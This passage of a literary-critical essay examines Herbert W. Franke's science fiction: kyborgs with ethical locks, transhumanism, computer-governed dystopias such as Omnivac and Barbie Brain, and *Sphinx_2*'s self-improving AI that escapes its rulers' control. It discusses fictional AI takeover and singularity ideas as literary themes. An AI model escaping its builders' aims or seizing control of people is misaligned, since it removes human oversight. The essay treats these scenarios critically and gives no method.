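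Franke also wanted safeguards. He wrote that a kyborg needs an ethical program, which in cybernetic terms means that its builders install "locks" against certain kinds of behaviour. This is a sensible precaution for a robot, similar to the laws that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots in the 1940s, but it is much more troubling when the being has a human brain. A lock against rebellion may work in the same way as a lock against murder, and the scientists of Nathan 4 could describe their research in almost the same words. The 1970 proposal leaves open who would choose the locks and whether the kyborg could object, while Franke's novels are largely about what happens when the wrong people choose.

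He did see moral reasons for human beings to hesitate, though. In the same 1970 article, he remarked that extraterrestrials need not share the scruples that might hold people back from breeding creatures for space travel or building kyborgs. He considered these methods feasible and thought they would be absolutely necessary for visits across such distances.

### Franke and transhumanism

Campoamor Stursberg calls Franke a firm opponent of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, but the organised movement formed in the 1980s and 1990s. Many of its members stress that adults should be free to alter their own bodies or to refuse. An opponent of that idea has to object to alterations even when a well-informed person chooses them, not only when a dictator imposes them.

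Campoamor Stursberg bases his claim on Franke's conviction that a work of art is always a product of the human mind, even if an algorithm generates it. That view concerns who deserves credit for a picture, so a transhumanist could hold it too, and someone who credited the machine might still object to surgery on a healthy body. In an interview with The Brooklyn Rail (2022), Franke described his cybernetic aesthetics as a rational theory with "no place for the myth of the artist". Together with the 1970 remark about thinking, this suggests he was quite comfortable explaining human abilities in technical terms.

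The fiction supports Campoamor Stursberg better than the theory of art does, because these novels do not promote human enhancement. In *Zone Null*, scientists conduct grotesque genetic experiments to give a bored population new attractions. Campoamor Stursberg thinks the rebels of *Der Elfenbeinturm* give up a lot for their bodiless freedom. In *Schule für Übermenschen*, trainees disappear, and in *Tod eines Unsterblichen*, a technology that might save a life does not help the patient.

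But Franke chose such plots partly because of his view of science fiction. According to Esselborn's memorial essay, he thought its main task was to explore the often unexpected and unwanted consequences of technical innovations. A writer with that aim will describe harmful enhancements whether or not he opposes enhancement. Franke's non-fiction had a different tone. In 1970 he and the physician Emil Heinz Graul published *Die unbewältigte Zukunft* ("The Unmastered Future"), which Bülow describes as full of facts and less critical than its title sounds. Bülow notes that West Germans were losing their faith in technology around then, and suspects that Franke sensed this and moved his speculation about the future into fiction. The change of mood can't fully explain the darker novels, because Franke had been writing about drugged soldiers and manipulated minds since 1961.

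Franke thought that human beings could be altered, and for some journeys would have to be, but he distrusted the institutions most likely to do it. "Firm opponent" is therefore too strong a description of him. In both novels, the people whose bodies and minds are at stake depend on authorities that hide their purposes, so neither book shows what Franke would have said about someone who understood the risks and chose freely.

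## Machine intelligence and the people who rule through it

Franke's rulers often hide their purposes, and some also hide their identities. Esselborn sorts the dictatorships in the novels by who holds power. One person rules in *Die Glasfalle*, *Schule für Übermenschen* and *Die Kälte des Weltraums* (1984). The rulers are anonymous in *Das Gedankennetz*, *Hiobs Stern* and *Sphinx_2* (2004). An infallible giant computer called Omnivac governs in *Der Elfenbeinturm*, and Esselborn considers *Zone Null* and *Ypsilon Minus* similar. He also describes a gentler kind of rule, "caring paternalism", which keeps order by looking after everybody. He finds it in *Flucht zum Mars* (2007) and, alongside dictatorship, in *Sphinx_2*.

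### Who gives the computer its orders?

How people can resist depends on who rules them. Rebels can kill a dictator, at least in principle. The soldier in *Die Glasfalle* gets the chance but lets it pass because, according to Campoamor Stursberg, he is convinced that life is impossible without a leader. If the rulers are anonymous, rebels first have to find out who they are. Rebels could switch off a computer, but in *Der Elfenbeinturm* the population depends on it for everything. Campoamor Stursberg concludes that if the rebels in that novel had won, human dictators would merely have replaced the computers, and nobody would have been freer or better off.

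Esselborn's memorial essay in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook divides the novels differently. According to the essay, anonymous rulers use the giant computers as tools in *Der Elfenbeinturm*, *Zone Null* and *Ypsilon Minus*, whereas the computers themselves rule in *Literary Pioneer*. If Omnivac governs, a rebel needs to know what aims its builders gave it and whether it still follows them. If people govern through Omnivac, its infallibility may be only a useful reputation, because they can pass off any decision as a calculation. A citizen who reads an order on a screen cannot tell whether Omnivac or the people behind it are governing.

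Esselborn credits Franke with two main achievements. He further developed the static political dystopia, a tradition that runs from the Russian novelist Yevgeny Zamyatin to George Orwell, and he brought in the computer as a means of controlling society and simulating reality. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the police can look into homes through a screen on the wall, but officers have to do this themselves, so Winston Smith never knows whether anyone is watching him. A computer can go through everybody's records every day, so a handful of people can supervise millions without a large police force or posters of a leader's face.

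### A dictator or a digital antagonist?

Critics agree that *Die Kälte des Weltraums* is about a dictatorship, but on little else. The novel is short, at 160 pages in Franke's collected edition. Esselborn, in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, gives its themes as the Nazi era and the Cold War, though the story may not be set in either period. Campoamor Stursberg discusses it in half a sentence about a rigged reality and a digital antagonist, which also covers *Schule für Übermenschen*. Neither critic explains what the machine does, who built it or whether it has aims of its own.

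The two descriptions are compatible if the dictator works through a computer, as the ruler in *Schule für Übermenschen* may do. The hero then fights the machine to reach the man who commands it. If the machine has taken over and pursues its own aims, Esselborn has put the novel in the wrong group. But he is probably right that the ruler is a person. He describes the ruler this way in both essays, although the essays conflict on the giant computers, and he co-edits the edition in which the novel reappeared in 2024.

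A rigged reality would suit both historical themes. In June 1944 the SS cleaned, painted and planted the ghetto of Theresienstadt before a Red Cross visit, and the delegate's report largely repeated what his hosts had shown him. The deception required gardeners, musicians and thousands of frightened prisoners. In November 1979 data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the American air defence command, and for several minutes the screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. In that case data alone produced the false reality, and nobody had intended it. Neither critic says that Franke had such cases in mind, but the cases show that a novel about the Nazis and the Cold War could also have been about simulation.

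According to Campoamor Stursberg, the heroes first free themselves from the false reality and then "try" to fight, but he does not report whether they succeed. Because they get free first, they can at least tell what they are fighting, while Barry Griffin in *Sirius Transit* never reaches that point.

### *Endzeit* and science without scientists

*Endzeit* (1985) is set 70,000 years from now, when only a few regions of the Earth are habitable and people live there in sealed, domed cities. Science has long since become a game for computers, and technology operates out of sight. The hero, Andres, known as Ramses, becomes a government librarian. According to the publisher's account on BookBeat, he realises that the post has drawn him into political intrigues that threaten to overwhelm him. He also notices signs of an approaching upheaval but cannot work out its meaning or consequences.

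There is still a government, and people still scheme for influence in it. No hostile machine appears in this account. The computers do not seem to want anything from the people in the domes, and they may have no aims beyond the game.

A society can end up like this without anyone forbidding research. A computer solves a problem faster than a researcher does, so researchers use it. Their students learn to operate the computer but not the method behind it. After another generation nobody can check a result by hand, and people notice an error only if a second computer finds it. The computers keep working even though nobody understands them, and in the end they choose the problems too, because people no longer know enough to ask for anything in particular.

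Campoamor Stursberg writes that Franke, as an expert in cybernetics, knew that every advance has a point of no return, after which dependence is absolute. In a decline like this one, that point might be the death of the last teacher who could do the work unaided, and hardly anyone would notice because the machines would keep running as before.

The players in *Der Orchideenkäfig* had already turned exploring planets into a sport, but they were human, and the ruined city made them curious again. In *Endzeit* the computers have taken over the game as well. They may be making excellent discoveries, but these can't satisfy anyone's curiosity or settle an argument if no person ever learns of them.

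The English novelist E. M. Forster had imagined a similar dependence in "The Machine Stops" (1909). People in his story live in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food and conversation. No one understands the whole Machine any more, and when it begins to fail, they cannot repair it. Forster's rebel wants to climb to the surface and breathe natural air.

Franke places hope underground, in the novel's caves. Campoamor Stursberg contrasts these caves, which have a psychological and dreamlike meaning, with the static, decadent domed cities where humanity languishes. He takes the caves' resemblance to Gothic cathedrals as a metaphor for reconciling nature and technology through art.

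Dripstone columns under a high vault look designed, although only water and limestone made them. A cathedral is engineered, yet its ribs and pillars remind many visitors of a forest. The domes are also engineered, but they are built to keep nature out. Someone who had grown up under a dome could learn from a cave that form can arise without a designer.

Franke studied caves as a scientist, and Ralf Bülow recalls in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook that he adapted radiocarbon dating to dripstones. Water seeping through soil takes up carbon dioxide, some of it radioactive, and deposits part of this carbon in the stone. Half of the radioactive carbon decays every 5,730 years, and after about 50,000 years too little is left to measure. The people of *Endzeit*, 70,000 years later, therefore could not use Franke's method to date a dripstone from his lifetime, though this is probably a coincidence.

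Esselborn writes in the memorial essay that order in Franke's societies stiffens into a kind of entropy, and that people need creativity and chance to counter it. Although entropy usually suggests disorder, it also increases as a gas in a sealed container evens out, until temperature and pressure are the same everywhere and no difference remains that could drive anything. A sealed city where everyone has enough and nobody needs to know anything could run down in a comparable way. The upheaval that Ramses senses would then be welcome even if it is dangerous.

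Ramses is an unusual hero for Franke because, in the publisher's account, he does not plan a revolt. He keeps books for the government and watches something approach, which neither the publisher nor Campoamor Stursberg identifies. If the caves do stand for a reconciliation, the people of the domes need to recover an interest in what lies outside the walls to be free, but they do not have to destroy their computers.

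### *Sphinx_2*

Domes return in *Sphinx_2*, nineteen years later. Much of the world is again uninhabitable, and humanity, according to the publisher's summary, is divided into two camps. The less privileged belong to an Alliance of Free Nations, while the rich live in a Union of Independent City-States, where tissue cultures and breeding machines produce the food and people amuse themselves with virtual walks, "emotion boxes" and "parasex". The rich therefore depend more on machines than the less privileged do, both for food and for emotions.

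Gareth, a young scientist, receives an unexpected visit from a representative of the Society for Gentle Suicide. He panics when people suggest that he has lung cancer, and it takes him a long time to find out what they really want from him. The publisher calls the book a novel about genetic research, cloning and unscrupulous science.

The visit shows how to put pressure on someone without threatening him. Gareth can't look at his own lungs, so he has to rely on images and laboratory results, and whoever controls those can tell him that he is dying. If he believes it, he may accept an offer of a gentle death as a kindness. The scene fits Esselborn's pairing of anonymous rulers with caring paternalism in this novel, since a society that helps people to die presents itself as one more service.

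The publisher does not mention an artificial intelligence, but Esselborn, in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, describes the novel as mainly about the development of an overpowering one. He sees it as an example of how Franke foresaw machines developing on their own into threatening "singularities". The word refers to the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than any person at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same again. People would soon be unable to follow what was happening, let alone stop it. The American novelist Vernor Vinge later popularized the term for that moment.

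Rebels who want to understand Omnivac can ask what its builders intended, but a machine that redesigns itself may not keep those intentions, so knowing them becomes less useful the longer it runs. Its rulers would have as much trouble understanding it as everyone else. Esselborn says that anonymous rulers govern in *Sphinx_2* and that the machine becomes overpowering, and both can be true if the rulers lose control of it.

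Cloning and artificial intelligence are also more closely related than the two descriptions suggest. Both produce something that may have a mind of its own, and someone must decide whether to treat it as a person or as property. The title would suit either subject. The Sphinx of Greek myth has a woman's head and a lion's body, which suggests genetic engineering, while the underscore and the number suggest a file name or the second version of a program.

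Esselborn's claim that Franke foresaw the development is too generous for a 2004 book. Vinge had published his essay on the singularity in 1993, and Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) is about a military supercomputer that outgrows its builders and loses interest in their wars. Franke himself had come close much earlier, in *Das Gedankennetz* (1961), though the mind in its machine is human. Campoamor Stursberg recounts the novel's opening, in which explorers use a computer to revive brains from a dead planet, and an awakened mind takes control of everything, including the explorers.

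### Barbie Brain and the flight to Mars

In *Flucht zum Mars*, set in the 23rd century, an artificial intelligence called Barbie Brain governs society openly. Eight people fly to Mars to find a two-century-old Chinese base said to contain relics of the last imperial dynasty, and television broadcasts everything they do. Five years after the novel came out, the Dutch venture Mars One announced that it would fund a settlement on Mars with a similar show. The venture went bankrupt in 2019.

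According to Campoamor Stursberg, nearly all the travellers are citizens whom the state considers not entirely reliable because they criticise it. Their leader, who is called Ramses like the librarian in *Endzeit*, eventually explains why they were chosen. An asteroid is about to destroy the Earth, and the expedition is meant to save them. The foundation art meets science lists Franke's last published novel, from 2007, as *Letzte Zuflucht Mars* ("Last Refuge Mars"), which is apparently the same book under a title that better suits the rescue.

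The plan soon fails. Androids capture the crew and take them to the base, though two get away. The treasure is a store of palladium, a precious metal that the Chinese had mined. The asteroid breaks up, and the few small pieces that reach the Earth do little damage. The palladium drives Ramses mad. He murders three of the others and tries to escape with a female accomplice, but the androids kill him. He has already started the ship's take-off sequence, so the four survivors must reach it before it leaves, while the androids are still a danger.

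Campoamor Stursberg calls the society under Barbie Brain centralised and dictatorial, while Esselborn lists the novel under caring paternalism, as an alternative to dictatorship. They may be describing the same government from different sides. Citizens who want only comfort and entertainment will experience it as care, which suits a machine named after a doll, while its critics find out that it keeps a list.

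The choice of crew is hard to explain under either description. A dictatorship that knew about the asteroid would probably save its supporters and leave its critics behind. A truly caring machine might want to save everybody, but could hardly do so with one ship. Ramses may also have arranged the rescue without Barbie Brain's knowledge. The asteroid is real, but his explanation deserves some caution because he later kills three of the people he says he is saving.

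Barbie Brain has little direct influence once the crew is on Mars. A radio signal takes between about three and twenty-two minutes to get there, so a computer on Earth cannot steer events as they happen. The machines on Mars are the androids, and Campoamor Stursberg presumes that the Chinese left them to guard the palladium. If so, they are deadly without having aims of their own, because they are still carrying out an old order after everyone who might have cancelled it has left the base. In Campoamor Stursberg's summary, however, they kill only one person, while Ramses kills three out of greed for the metal.

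### How pessimistic was Franke?

Campoamor Stursberg finds a constant anguish about all-powerful technology throughout Franke's work. He thinks the warning against handing our identity to machines applies even when they seem to make life easier. Esselborn thinks Franke shows technology as ambivalent. Computers perfect surveillance, and artificial minds may become humanity's opponents, but the worlds where this happens are not closed, and people can use the same machines to change them.

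*Endzeit* and *Sphinx_2* support Campoamor Stursberg's warning best. People in *Endzeit* have stopped trying to find things out, and people in *Sphinx_2* get their emotions from a box. Nobody seems to have forced them. But his interpretation of the caves in *Endzeit* is more hopeful than his general thesis, because people who can reconcile nature and technology have not passed a point of no return. *Flucht zum Mars* fits the thesis less well. Its androids are dangerous, but humans commit the worst crimes in it, and the dictator Esselborn finds in *Die Kälte des Weltraums* is also human.

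Esselborn claims that Franke's worlds remain open to change and that computers also serve liberation. The later novels support only the first claim well, through the signs of upheaval in *Endzeit*. The best evidence for the second is in *Ypsilon Minus* (1976), where the clerk uses his programming skill and searches for lost documents describing the whole computer system, because they would let him dismantle its control over the citizens. Neither critic describes anyone in the four later novels who uses a computer to get free.

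A warning is weak evidence of pessimism, since there is little point in warning people about something they cannot avoid. *Wiener Zeitung*, quoted by Schweitzer Online, praised Franke for warning against misuse, a word that implies there is a proper use. The publisher's text for Franke's *Die Glasfalle* calls hope the novel's leitmotif, and the documents that close the novel give some support for that.

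The last novel, *Flucht zum Mars*, seems less hopeful. The regime's critics flee, much like the characters of the 1960s novels in Esselborn's account. No one in Campoamor Stursberg's summary challenges Barbie Brain, which presumably still governs the Earth that the four survivors can return to if they reach their ship in time.
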